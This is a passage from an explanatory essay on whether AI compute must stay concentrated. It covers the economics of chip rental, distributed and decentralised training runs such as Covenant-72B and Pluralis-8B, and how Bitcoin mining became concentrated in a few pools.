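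Big buyers get only a small discount on chips, and getting chips at all probably matters more. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) points out that high fixed costs favour firms that can reserve scarce capacity years in advance. In April 2026, Anthropic signed deals with Amazon and Google for several more gigawatts of computing capacity.

Size can be a handicap in getting electricity. American requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities also worry that an AI company might go bankrupt after they have built power lines for it. Epoch AI thinks this is probably one reason OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on larger technology companies to build their data centres instead of borrowing to build their own.

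Even two of the best-known AI companies have needed somebody richer to borrow for them, and a cooperative would find borrowing harder still. Suppose a chip and its share of the building cost $30,000, which the owner pays off over five years. The payments would be about $7,100 a year at 6% interest and about $8,900 at 15%, or a quarter more.

Finally, a successful model helps to pay for the next one. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In 2025, it took in about $4.5 billion and spent about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion on training, according to figures Epoch AI took from press reports. Investors covered the difference because they expected growth. Developers with fewer customers have less to show investors. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's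 *Leading AI companies*.

### Why small owners would rent their chips to large ones

These advantages make a chip worth more to a large developer than to a small owner, so both can gain if the small owner gives it up for a price. The invented prices below, each for one chip, illustrate this for the cooperative of 400 members with eight chips.

| | The cooperative serves its own customers | A large developer uses the chip |
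|---|---|---|
| Price of an hour in use | $2.00 | $2.50 |
| Share of hours in use | 50% | 80% |
| Average revenue per hour | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| Hosting and electricity per hour | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Left over per hour | $0.50 | $1.50 |

The developer charges more because it has a better model, and its chips are busier because it has more customers. The developer could offer the cooperative $1.50 for every hour, busy or idle. After paying for hosting and electricity, the cooperative would keep $1.00 an hour instead of $0.50, and the developer would make $0.50. The cooperative's annual surplus would rise from about $35,000 to $70,000, or from $88 to $175 per member.

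The developer could also buy the chips. If they last three more years, the cooperative can make about $210,000 by renting them out, and the developer can make about $315,000 by owning them. Ignoring interest and risk, any price between those two amounts leaves both sides better off, so ownership can become concentrated again without anyone forcing it.

Members who wanted to keep the developer off their server would each give up about $88 a year. Some might gladly accept that loss, but one cooperative's refusal would make no difference to the developer's power. So every cooperative could end up renting its server to the developer, even if all of them would prefer that none did.

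SpaceX, which owns far more compute than any cooperative could, has made a similar choice. Its Colossus data centre reportedly used less than half its capacity in 2025. IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*, citing The New York Times, reports that Elon Musk temporarily renamed an engineering group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete" in August 2026. He also reportedly told staff that revenue per chip mattered more than benchmark scores. A Morningstar analyst says renting out compute now brings in substantially more than SpaceX's own model, Grok. Still, SpaceX said in its stock market filing, quoted in Willison (2026), that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while renting capacity to Anthropic.

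SpaceX also kept ownership and possession of the chips, and it can eventually cancel the contracts and take back the use of them. A cooperative that rented out its chips on those terms would keep some leverage that it would lose by selling them.

A law against selling the chips would help by stopping a developer from buying the server outright and members from permanently giving up their stake in a bad year. But the developer could instead lease the server for three years, after which the chips might be worth very little. Lawmakers could limit leases to 30 days. The developer would ordinarily keep renewing and the server would do the same work, but members would have about twelve chances a year to stop that work, provided the firm hosting the server obeyed them.

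A ban on renting would keep the developer off the server, but it would also cost the cooperative half its surplus and leave the chips idle half the time. Even a ban on sales would make loans more expensive, because banks couldn't sell the borrower's property after a default. The developer could also get around all these rules by buying new chips.

### One owner, many sites

A company doesn't have to put all its chips in one place to have these advantages. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several neighbouring data-centre buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

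Epoch AI worked out how far a company could spread a single training run. Its hypothetical run uses 10 gigawatts, more than the capacity of America's largest power plant, divided among 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site is next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable joins the sites in a ring. Every site holds a copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data. After each step, the sites combine their updates to the weights so that all the copies stay the same.

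The question is whether they can do this fast enough. The run takes 100 days and about 1.8 million steps, which leaves about 4.8 seconds for each. Epoch wants the exchange to add no more than 5%, so the sites have about a quarter of a second to complete it. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Sending the changes takes much longer, because the model has 72 trillion weights and each change takes up 16 bits:

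72 trillion × 16 bits ÷ 6,000 trillion bits per second ≈ 0.19 seconds

The two delays together only just fit within the time available. The links would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but the whole network would cost only about $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion cost of building the data centres, excluding chips. In the worst case, training would take five days longer than on a single site.

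Over a 10-gigabit internet connection, each exchange would take about 32 hours and the whole run more than 6,000 years. Separate owners who can't pay for their own cables would need a training method that exchanges far less data.

Epoch's design is theoretical, and companies can run into problems when they link real sites. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites Bloomberg reporting that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. SpaceX then rented the site out. Epoch expects companies to prefer a single campus as long as they can find enough power for it, because long links add points of failure and require permits in many places, but to spread out for clusters above 10 gigawatts. Microsoft is already planning a network of distant data centres for training.

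The 23 sites would be in many towns, but one company could own all the chips and decide what they run, so spreading out the hardware would not necessarily limit the company's power. Local officials might have some leverage, since they could stop work at a site in their area. But if one average site dropped out and the company could route data around it, a 100-day training run would take about 105 days. Officials or other owners would have to stop about half the sites to double the training time.

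### How developers with less compute keep up

Some smaller developers follow closely behind the leaders, which is the strongest evidence against the importance of scale. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or learning from their models.

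A shortage of chips gives developers a good reason to invent better methods, and DeepSeek has found several that save compute. But rich companies can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The best-known advances, including reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, came from OpenAI and Google.

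Copying is quicker than inventing. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. The team's system scored about 80% on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, and may have used about half the compute. Several developers also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But the leaders can copy too, particularly from developers who publish their work, and they keep improving their own models while a copier trains its version.

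Epoch AI thinks that distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps small developers most. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 79.8% on AIME, a difficult mathematics test. A model distilled from it with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, while one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation lets a developer reach the same performance with several times less compute, but not ten times less. Distillation also gives leading developers some control over their followers, because they can keep their best models to themselves.

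Epoch concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier. I put more weight on how small their lag is. If everyone's compute grows fourfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute needs about 20 months to reach what the leader has now. Yet the best open-weight models, many of them from Chinese companies with far less compute, have trailed by about four months. Better methods, copying and distillation must be making up much of the difference, although some of these models may do better on tests than in ordinary use.

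Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* says that what the best models can do is likely to be widely available in less than a year, including in open models that run on a personal computer. This helps people who want a useful model that nobody can take away. But it doesn't remove the leaders' advantage, because a company whose lead lasts only a few months must soon pay for another model, and the companies with the most revenue can best afford to.

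### Limits on the largest runs

Each additional unit of compute also adds less than the last. Under a common rule for dividing compute between a model's size and its training data, the compute needed grows with the square of the number of weights, so ten times the compute trains a model only about three times as large. But a slightly better model can win most of the customers, so a small technical lead may be worth a great deal of money.

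Data movement could eventually limit the size of a single training run. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* calculated that a three-month run larger than about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would start to waste much of its hardware because chips would wait too long for data. That threshold is about 40 times Epoch's estimate of Grok 4's training compute. At 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, adding chips would no longer help.

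The higher limit comes from the time a signal takes to pass between chips. In Epoch's example, a model has 120 layers, and each layer needs four exchanges per training step, at 9 microseconds each. A step therefore takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so about 1.8 billion steps fit in three months. If the model processes 4 million tokens per step and needs 20 tokens of training data for every weight, it can have at most about 400 trillion weights.

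Processing more tokens in each step would raise both limits, until the extra tokens stopped improving the model much. By one estimate, developers could raise the lower of the two limits to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP this way. The 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites, which would use 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in total, already relies on this method and would process 1.1 billion tokens in each step.

If the leaders reached a firm limit on the size of a training run, smaller developers could match their largest runs, but the leaders could still run more experiments and serve more customers.

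### What would show that scale matters less

The clearest sign would be developers catching up with the leaders in capability while still having only a tenth of their compute. So far the best open models, at least, haven't been catching up.

Followers may be able to skip the leaders' failed experiments. If so, final training runs should take up a larger share of followers' R&D spending than of leaders'. Epoch AI estimates that share at 22.6% for MiniMax but only 12.3% for Z.ai, compared with 9.6% for OpenAI. With three companies and wide margins of error, this evidence could support either side.

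Rental contracts may give an earlier sign that scale matters less, because medium-sized owners would start taking back the chips they rent out once they could earn more by running their own models. SpaceX has been moving the other way. In November 2026 Musk said Anthropic was very likely to keep renting from SpaceX and wanted much more capacity, possibly another 10 gigawatts.

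## Whether scattered machines can train a competitive model

Small owners who rent out their chips depend on large developers for income, and those who run open models depend on others to publish them. Decentralised training would let them connect their machines over the ordinary internet and train their own models. Several groups have now trained models with billions of weights this way. The largest well-documented run used roughly a thousandth of the compute that xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025. The organisers of these networks can still decide whose machines take part.

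### Why the internet is too slow

Machines training one model together, like the 23 sites in Epoch's hypothetical run, normally average their changes to the weights after every step, in which they process one batch of data. In a data centre, a step can take less than a second.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out how long the averaging would take over home connections that upload at 60 megabits a second. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, one exchange would take

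2 × 671 billion weights × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

The factor of 2 is there because each machine sends its changes and then receives the average. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, so the machines would need about 235,000 exchanges, one per batch. At eight days per exchange, training would take about 5,000 years. A model small enough to finish each exchange in ten minutes could have only about 600 million weights.

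Home machines also differ in speed and go offline without warning, and some owners may cheat. Epoch AI thinks good engineering can deal with these problems, and that slow connections are the harder problem.

### Sending less, less often

The most important remedy is for machines to exchange changes less often. In DiLoCo, a method Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, each machine trains its own copy of the model for many steps between exchanges. Suppose a weight starts at 10.0, and after 100 steps one machine has moved it to 10.4 and another to 10.8. They average the two changes and both continue from 10.6, with one exchange instead of 100. Douillard and colleagues found that machines could go up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Exchanging changes every 500 steps would by itself cut the 5,000 years to about ten.

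The machines can also shrink what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Covenant AI, a company that organises decentralised training, combined two ways of doing this. Each machine divides its changes into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest from each block. It then rounds each of those to 2 bits and adds 12 bits to show which weight it belongs to. Each block takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction.

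The machine leaves 98% of the changes unsent each round, but it keeps most of what it didn't send and adds it to the next round's changes, so a small change that keeps pointing the same way eventually grows large enough to send.

Covenant AI's machines trained for 30 steps between exchanges. Thirty times 146 is about 4,400, and dividing the 5,000 years by that would cut them to about 14 months. Machines can avoid some of the remaining delay by training on one part of the model while they exchange another. Epoch AI calculates that better compression and this overlap could have let an early decentralised run use about 250 times more compute on the same connections, though nobody has tested all the methods together at that scale.

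These methods have a cost, because copies that train separately drift apart and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. By Epoch AI's reading of later DiLoCo experiments, going from one machine to eight does as much harm as using 1.5 times less compute. If every further eightfold increase did the same harm, the penalty for 10,000 machines would be

1.5 raised to the power (log 10,000 ÷ log 8) ≈ 1.5^4.4 ≈ 6

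10,000 machines would need about six times as many FLOP as a data centre to train an equally good model. This estimate extrapolates far beyond a measurement on a handful of machines, so the true penalty could be larger or smaller.

### Splitting the model itself

DiLoCo requires every participant to hold the whole model. At 16 bits per weight, DeepSeek-V3 takes up more than 1.3 terabytes, far more than a home graphics card can store. But a single layer of Meta's Llama 3 70B needs only about 2 gigabytes, according to *Decentralized Training Looms*, an early manifesto from Pluralis, a company that builds these networks. So machines can divide the layers among themselves. The first group of machines works on each piece of text and passes its results to the next group, as on an assembly line.

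The results are also large. In Pluralis' own 8-billion-weight model, each handover would be about 671 megabits, which would take more than three seconds on a 200-megabit-per-second connection. The company redesigned the model so that everything passed between groups could be represented with about a hundredth as many numbers, which cuts the transfer to about 0.03 seconds plus the signal's travel time.

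This approach gets easier as models grow. Doubling a model's width doubles the size of each handover, but the arithmetic between handovers takes four times as long, which leaves more time to transfer data while the machines compute. Dividing a bigger model among more groups cancels part of that gain, because each extra handover adds a delay.

Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines even better, because each machine can produce attempts at a problem without exchanging data until it finishes. In INTELLECT-2, the company Prime Intellect used a large network of contributors to improve an existing 32-billion-weight model. Producing the attempts took four times as much compute as training on them. But such a network still needs a finished model to start from, and Prime Intellect trained a larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

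### What the networks have trained

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens. For Covenant-72B, that is 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The last column below compares each run with the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch's estimates imply for Grok 4.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 8,300 times as much |
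| Consilience, first run (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 times as much |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,100 times as much |
| Pluralis-8B (June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 times as much |

INTELLECT-1 was Prime Intellect's first large training run. It used up to 14 machines with eight H100s each, all belonging to participants the organisers had approved. The machines trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent seven or eight minutes exchanging their changes to the model.

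INTELLECT-1 was a weak model. Lidin and colleagues tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets about 25%, and it scored 32.7%. Meta's Llama 2 7B, a smaller model trained in a data centre on twice as much data, scored 41.7%. Consilience, from the company Nous Research, scored 24.2% after its first run, despite using nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1.

Covenant-72B did much better, scoring 67.1% on the same exam, slightly more than Llama 2 70B and K2, two models of similar size trained in data centres. It was behind both on some other tests, and after further training for conversation it solved 64% of a set of school mathematics problems, while K2 solved 79%. However, it took less compute to train than either model. This is the best evidence so far that a decentralised model can be about as good as a centralised one of the same size. But Llama 2 dates from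 2023, so Covenant-72B is still far from competing with today's best models.

The exchange time reported in the Covenant paper doesn't seem to fit the connection speeds. Lidin and colleagues report that the machines trained for 20 minutes at a time and then took 70 seconds to exchange their changes to the model, on connections limited to 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads. But one compressed set of changes to 72 billion weights is about 16 gigabits, which would take over two minutes to upload at that speed. Downloading 16 other sets would take more than eight minutes. The figures would roughly fit if the limits were in megabytes a second, which are eight times as large, but few homes have a connection that fast.

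The company 0G Labs disputes Covenant-72B's size record. In a press release, 0G Labs (2026) said it had trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025, over connections of 1 gigabit a second and using technology developed with China Mobile. The number of weights doesn't show how much training a model has had. For example, a 107-billion-weight model trained on 10 billion tokens would need about a tenth of INTELLECT-1's compute. The company said it was retraining the model in public and would release the weights, which should allow outsiders to judge it.

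### Strangers' graphics cards

Pluralis-8B came closest to using ordinary people's machines. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that trained it. The system divided the model into seven stages and put copies of each stage on several machines. Separate programs called trainers sent each piece of text through one machine per stage, favouring faster machines and skipping any that had failed. The copies of a stage trained independently, but every 20 steps they averaged 5% of their weights in the background, so each weight was averaged once every 400 steps.

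Over 40 days, 330 contributor machines took part, most with consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, since some left and came back. Around step 40,000 a large group left at once, and the model recovered within a few thousand steps without anyone intervening.

Per unit of computing speed, the run processed 63% as many tokens as a comparable run on H100s in a data centre. The model's errors stayed only slightly worse than those of a centralised version, though that version ran for less than half as long. Both used the same compressed design, so the comparison measures the harm from unreliable machines but not any harm from the compression.

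Pluralis received requests to join from 612 internet addresses and admitted 208. It allowed only 60 contributor machines at a time. The last stage was slowing everything down, but Pluralis chose not to add more of its own machines there because extra copies of the stage were more likely to drift apart. Finding volunteers may therefore be easier than putting them all to work on one model.

The network was small, with a combined peak speed of about 40,000 trillion operations a second, roughly that of 40 H100s. At 63% efficiency, about 25 H100s in one building could have done the same work in the same time. That is about three of the 400-member cooperative's servers. Renting 25 H100s for 40 days would cost about $41,000 at the earlier rate of $1.70 an hour each. Pluralis has shown that people can train a model on strangers' graphics cards, which many researchers doubted, but not yet at the scale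 needed to compete with a large developer.

Covenant-72B used more compute but required far more from each participant, who needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Renting those would cost about $25,000 a month at the earlier price for a Blackwell chip. The cooperative, with its eight H100s, couldn't have joined. It couldn't have joined Pluralis-8B either, because Pluralis excluded nearly all data-centre chips to prove that it could train a model without them. Its server would have met INTELLECT-1's hardware requirement exactly, but Prime Intellect would have had to approve it.

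### How long catching up would take

Epoch AI estimates that the compute in decentralised runs grew 600,000-fold between 2020 and 2025, or about 20-fold a year, while the compute in the largest centralised runs recently grew about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year. A 1,000-fold gap would close in

log 1,000 ÷ log 4 ≈ 5 years

Epoch AI estimates that decentralised training would take five and a half years to catch up. That corresponds to a compute gap of about 2,000-fold and a date of mid-2031. A decentralised run might also need more compute to reach equal quality. If it needed six times as much, catching up would take another 1.3 years.

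The runs in the table give reason to doubt the 20-fold rate. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, whose technical report appeared 15 months earlier, in December 2024. That is about fivefold growth a year, no faster than the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but at the 20-fold rate, a run at the time of Covenant-72B would have been about five times as large. The largest frontier runs have probably also grown since Grok 4, which is more than a year old. If they have kept growing fivefold a year, by mid-2026 they were using about 5,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B did.

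The network is also slow. The batch sizes in the Covenant paper imply that about 17 participants processed 200 million tokens every 21 minutes, or about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that speed, a run the size of Grok 4's would take more than 200 years. Epoch AI had estimated the network's speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, more than ten times higher, but even then the run would take about 18 years.

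Whether decentralised training can keep growing depends on how many machines its organisers can attract. Epoch AI looks for a ceiling in other projects that pooled people's computers:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers for research on proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. In 100 days that would add up to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for a model like GPT-4 but only a twenty-fifth of Grok 4's compute.
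- Bitcoin's network, whose owners earn money from their machines, represents about $30 billion of equipment and buildings. The same money would buy a one-gigawatt AI data centre, which could train a model with about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

From these, Epoch AI concludes that the networks could grow another 30-fold to 3,000-fold, and that their rapid growth could last three to six years. At fivefold growth a year from Grok 4's level in mid-2025, the largest centralised runs would have passed 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by about September 2026. A training network at the upper end of Epoch AI's range, as large as Bitcoin's, would therefore already be slightly behind a leading developer, and would fall further behind unless it kept growing. Epoch AI thinks decentralised developers are unlikely to gather as much compute as frontier developers this decade.

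Pluralis is more optimistic. It argues in its manifesto that customers choose the best model, so a network that could assemble more compute than any company would win even if each operation cost it more. Scattered machines, it adds, need no expensive cooling and can sit wherever electricity is cheap. Its main evidence is again Bitcoin, whose machines drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, while the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw 240 megawatts. That comparison is dated, because the largest AI data centre can now draw nearly four times as much power as those H100s. Bitcoin miners also receive coins straight away, whereas people who train a model earn something only if customers later pay to use it.

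For people who want a check on powerful companies, decentralised training is at present mostly insurance against developers no longer publishing their models. As long as developers keep publishing models that trail the best by about four months, nobody needs a network to produce one that competes with models from 2023. If they stopped, a network might spend its compute on improving the last good open model instead of starting from nothing. Covenant-72B's run would have cost about $1.1 million at the rental prices used earlier, so a few thousand cooperatives could easily pay for something similar, though paying for a frontier model would be much harder.

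### Who decides which machines count

Saboteurs could join a network that is open to anybody and ruin the model by sending false updates. Organisers therefore need some way to filter out bad work, and whoever operates that filter has power over the network.

In Agora, a gatekeeper called the Authorizer checks that a machine is fast enough and runs unaltered software, assigns it a stage to work on, and issues a credential that soon expires. The machines then check one another's credentials without contacting the Authorizer. But Pluralis can exclude a machine by refusing to renew its credential, and it can change the requirements for joining during the run.

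The company also kept other important jobs for itself. Only its machines ran the first and last stages and averaged the weights, and they saved the copies of each stage that newcomers downloaded. It ran 44 of the roughly 100 machines in the network at any time. The 24 that ran the first and last stages supplied 30% of the computing speed, and if the other 20 were equally fast, Pluralis supplied about 56%. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that "this run was not decentralized" and say they eventually want to do without a central organiser. Until then, a government that wanted to stop such a run would only need to order one company to do so, even if the contributors lived in 50 countries.

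Pluralis has an unusual plan for making contributors owners of the model. Each machine holds the weights of one stage, and the trainers that direct the work hold none, which is meant to prevent any single party from ever having the full weights. Anyone who had them all could sell the model or give it away, leaving the people who trained it with nothing to charge for. If the model exists only as pieces on the contributors' machines, customers must pay the network to use it, and the network can divide the income among the contributors. That income could pay for the next model, and the prospect of a share could give people a reason to contribute before any customers arrive.

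In Pluralis-8B, one party apparently had all the pieces of the model, since Pluralis had machines on every stage and stored the saved copies. In a more open network, an outsider might also collect them. If the network assigned machines to seven stages at random, someone who kept adding machines under different names would need about 18 on average to get at least one on each stage. Pluralis-8B's design alone can't stop a determined outsider from doing this, but Avraham and colleagues cite a further method meant to prevent anyone from extracting usable weights from a machine.

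Splitting the model could also give contributors a kind of veto. Most stages in Pluralis-8B had about 15 machines, and if all those on one stage stopped, the whole model would stop. Each stage is useless without the others, like the parts of Hart and Moore's yacht. But the gatekeeper could assign new machines to the missing stage and load a saved copy onto them. Contributors would keep their veto only if they controlled both which machines could join and the saved copies.

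Covenant-72B was trained without a list of approved participants. A program called a validator tested whether each participant's changes improved the model and chose which to include. On average, 24 participants submitted changes in each round and the validator accepted about 17, with a maximum of 20. At least 70 took part in the run overall. The scoring rules were public, and the system limited how much any one participant could shift the model. The training run used Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in its own currency, TAO.

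Covenant AI later left Bittensor after a bitter dispute about who controlled the network. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, called Bittensor "decentralisation theatre" and accused Jacob Steeves, one of its founders, of having far more control than the public believed. Covenant said that it had lost its moderator rights and the payments to its parts of the network, and that visible sales of tokens had put it under financial pressure. BTC-ECHO noted that nobody had independently confirmed these accusations. TAO's price fell by about 18%.

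People close to Steeves then announced a plan to tie ownership of each part of Bittensor more closely to tokens that the owners lock up. This might protect a team like Covenant from arbitrary decisions, but it would favour those who can afford to lock up the most tokens, such as large companies.

After the dispute, anyone with enough compute could still run Covenant-72B, because Covenant AI had published the weights. Under Pluralis' plan, a network would give up that protection in exchange for income. If a network kept its model in pieces and then broke up in a similar dispute, its members could lose the model.

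## What Bitcoin mining shows about dispersed hardware

Bitcoin is the longest test so far of whether strangers can run a network on their own machines without anyone taking charge. Its designer expected ordinary computers to do the work. Specialised machines soon replaced them, and a few firms now direct most of those machines. But in 2017, most of the firms backed a change to Bitcoin's rules that many users opposed, and the change failed.

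### How mining works

Bitcoin has no bank to keep the official record of payments, so thousands of computers keep copies and need a way to agree on what to add. About every ten minutes, one participant, called a miner, adds a batch of payments, called a block, and receives new coins. Miners compete to add the next block by guessing. A miner's machine puts the block and a trial number through a formula whose results look random, and it wins if the result is small enough. Nobody knows a faster method, so a miner with 1% of the world's guessing power wins about 1% of the blocks. When miners add machines, the network makes winning harder so that blocks keep arriving at the same rate.

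In *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that proposed the currency, Nakamoto called voting by computing power "one-CPU-one-vote", a CPU being the main processor of an ordinary computer. If each internet address had carried a vote, anyone who collected thousands of addresses could have taken over, but computing power is hard to fake. Millions of people owned a CPU, so the votes could be spread widely.

Bitcoin's design is safe as long as honest miners have most of the computing power. A group with a majority could take back its own recent payments or keep other people's payments out of the record. It couldn't award itself a million coins, because every computer that keeps a full copy of the record checks each new block and rejects any that breaks the rules.

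### How small advantages crowd out small miners

Mining repeats one calculation, so manufacturers designed chips that do nothing else, and ordinary computers could no longer compete. *Bitcoin: A Natural Oligopoly* (Arnosti and Weinberg, 2018) reports that a leading mining machine in 2018 cost about $2,000 and used about $2,000 of electricity a year in an average American home. Someone who ran it at home for two years would pay about $6,000. A company with electricity at half the price would pay about $4,000, even without bulk discounts.

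Arnosti and Weinberg modeled how such cost differences affect the whole market. Miners compete for a prize of fixed value, and each decides how much computing power to buy. If rewards are proportional to computing power and everyone has the same costs, all miners take part and get equal shares. But if one miner's costs are 20% lower than another's, and the higher-cost miner still finds it worthwhile to mine, the lower-cost miner must have at least 20% of all the computing power. The company in the example, whose costs are a third lower, would have at least a third.

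A miner can stay in business as long as its lower-cost rivals' advantages add up to less than 100%, where each rival's advantage is the percentage by which its costs are lower than the miner's. For example, a miner would drop out if three rivals had costs 20% lower and five had costs 10% lower, because those advantages add up to 110%.

Economies of scale can concentrate mining even when everyone pays the same prices. Arnosti and Weinberg represent them by raising each miner's spending to a power α, a little above 1, before dividing the prize:

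miner's share = (miner's spending)^α ÷ the sum of (spending)^α over all miners

With α = 1.1, a miner who doubles its spending counts for 2.14 times as much. Each miner keeps adding machines until another dollar of spending brings in just a dollar. At that point, with the prize set at 1,

spending = α × share × (1 − share)

A miner stays only if its share of the prize at least covers its spending, which requires

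share ≥ 1 − 1/α

For α = 1.1, that is about 9.1%, so at most 11 miners can take part. Suppose 12 equal miners share a prize of $1 million. Each would win about $83,300 but spend about $84,000, so one would leave. With 11 miners, each wins and spends about $90,900 and breaks even.

The algebra is sound, but the number of miners depends heavily on α, which Arnosti and Weinberg don't measure. If α were 100/99, there could be 100 miners, which many people would consider dispersed enough. The model also treats hardware as a single purchase and leaves out people who mine as a hobby or a lottery. It still explains why mining could become concentrated without anyone setting out to control it. There is little evidence about who owns the machines, because miners often hide their ownership, but Arnosti and Weinberg cite a 2017 study that found that eleven large organisations controlled more than half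 of the world's mining power.

### Why miners join pools

Even a miner with cheap electricity can go years without winning a block. Miners worldwide find a block about every ten minutes, so a miner with one millionth of the world's mining power wins one about every 19 years on average, with a 37% chance of winning none in that time. According to EconoTimes' *Independent Bitcoin Miners Find 41 Blocks So Far in 2026* (2026), independent miners found only 41 blocks in 2026 up to 28 November. These were fewer than one in a thousand of all blocks mined in that period, and were worth about $187,000 each.

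Miners therefore form pools. A pool operator sends the same block to all its members, who try different numbers and send back near misses to prove that they are working. When one of them wins, the operator divides the coins according to how much work each did. A pool with 5% of the world's mining power wins about seven blocks a day, and the miner with a millionth of the world's power gets about $3.70 from each. That comes to $27 a day before fees, the same average as mining alone, but paid daily.

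Cong, He and colleagues (2021) argue in *Decentralized Mining in Centralized Pools* that miners need not all join the largest pool to get a steady income, because they can spread their machines over several pools. Luck typically changes the monthly income of a pool with 5% of the computing power by about 7%, and that of a pool with 30% by about 3%. A miner who divides machines evenly among six pools of 5% also gets a variation of about 3%. Cong and colleagues find that large pools charge higher fees, attract disproportionately few miners and grow more slowly. They conclude that pooling still does harm, because it makes mining less risky, which leads miners to buy more machines and use much more electricity.

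Many pools now pay members a fixed amount for their work whether or not the pool wins, which gives members less reason to use several pools. The operator takes on the risk of bad luck instead, and could run out of money. *Blockchain mining in pools* (2021) calculates the chance of this happening. A large operator wins more regularly and needs smaller reserves relative to its size, so fixed payments probably favour large pools.

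### What happened when one pool got too big

The pool GHash.io grew quickly in 2013 and 2014 by charging no fees. In January 2014 it reached 42% of the world's mining power. Miners began to leave, and its share fell to 38% within a day, according to CoinDesk's *CEX.IO Slow to Respond as Fears of 51% Attack Spread* (2014). Its share then grew again, and on 13 June Hacking Distributed (2014) announced that the pool had passed 50% and that "Bitcoin is no longer decentralized".

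Princeton CITP's *Bitcoin Mining Now Dominated by One Pool* (2014) discusses two reasons not to worry about GHash, the dominant pool. If GHash had cheated, the price of Bitcoin would have collapsed, reducing the value of what GHash stole and of its future rewards. Its members could also have left. But the post points out that a pool could keep its members by sharing what it stole, and that it is hard to negotiate with anyone who has the power to wreck the system.

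This time, some members left. BitFury, a large owner of mining machines, moved some of its computing power to other pools and said it would move more if GHash came too close to 51% again (Cryptonewz, 2014). By 17 July, GHash's share had fallen to 33% and it had promised to stay below 40% (Pick, *GHash commits to 39.99% hashrate cap at mining summit*, 2014). The promise alone gave little assurance, since GHash had broken a similar one in June (SiliconANGLE, *Did GHash.io deliver another empty promise?*, 2014). The price of Bitcoin had dropped by as much as 11% in 12 hours, so members who owned coins or machines had a direct financial reason to leave.

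A small group of pools dominates Bitcoin mining today, but no single pool does, which fits the argument of Cong and colleagues. *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (b10c, 2025) counts the blocks that carried each pool's name, and D-Central's *Bitcoin Mining Pool Centralization* gives a similar count for the month to mid-June 2026.

| Period | Two largest pools | Six largest pools |
|---|---|---|
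| May 2017 | Under 30% | Under 65% |
| 2019 to 2022 | About 35% | About 75% |
| December 2023 | Over 55% | 90% |
| Month to mid-June 2026 | 46% | 82% |

In June 2026 the American pool Foundry had 27% of Bitcoin mining, AntPool 19% and F2Pool 12%. Hashrate Index's *Top Bitcoin Mining Pools* ranks them in the same order for a later week, with F2Pool at 16%. Foundry reached 30% in January 2023 and hasn't grown much since.

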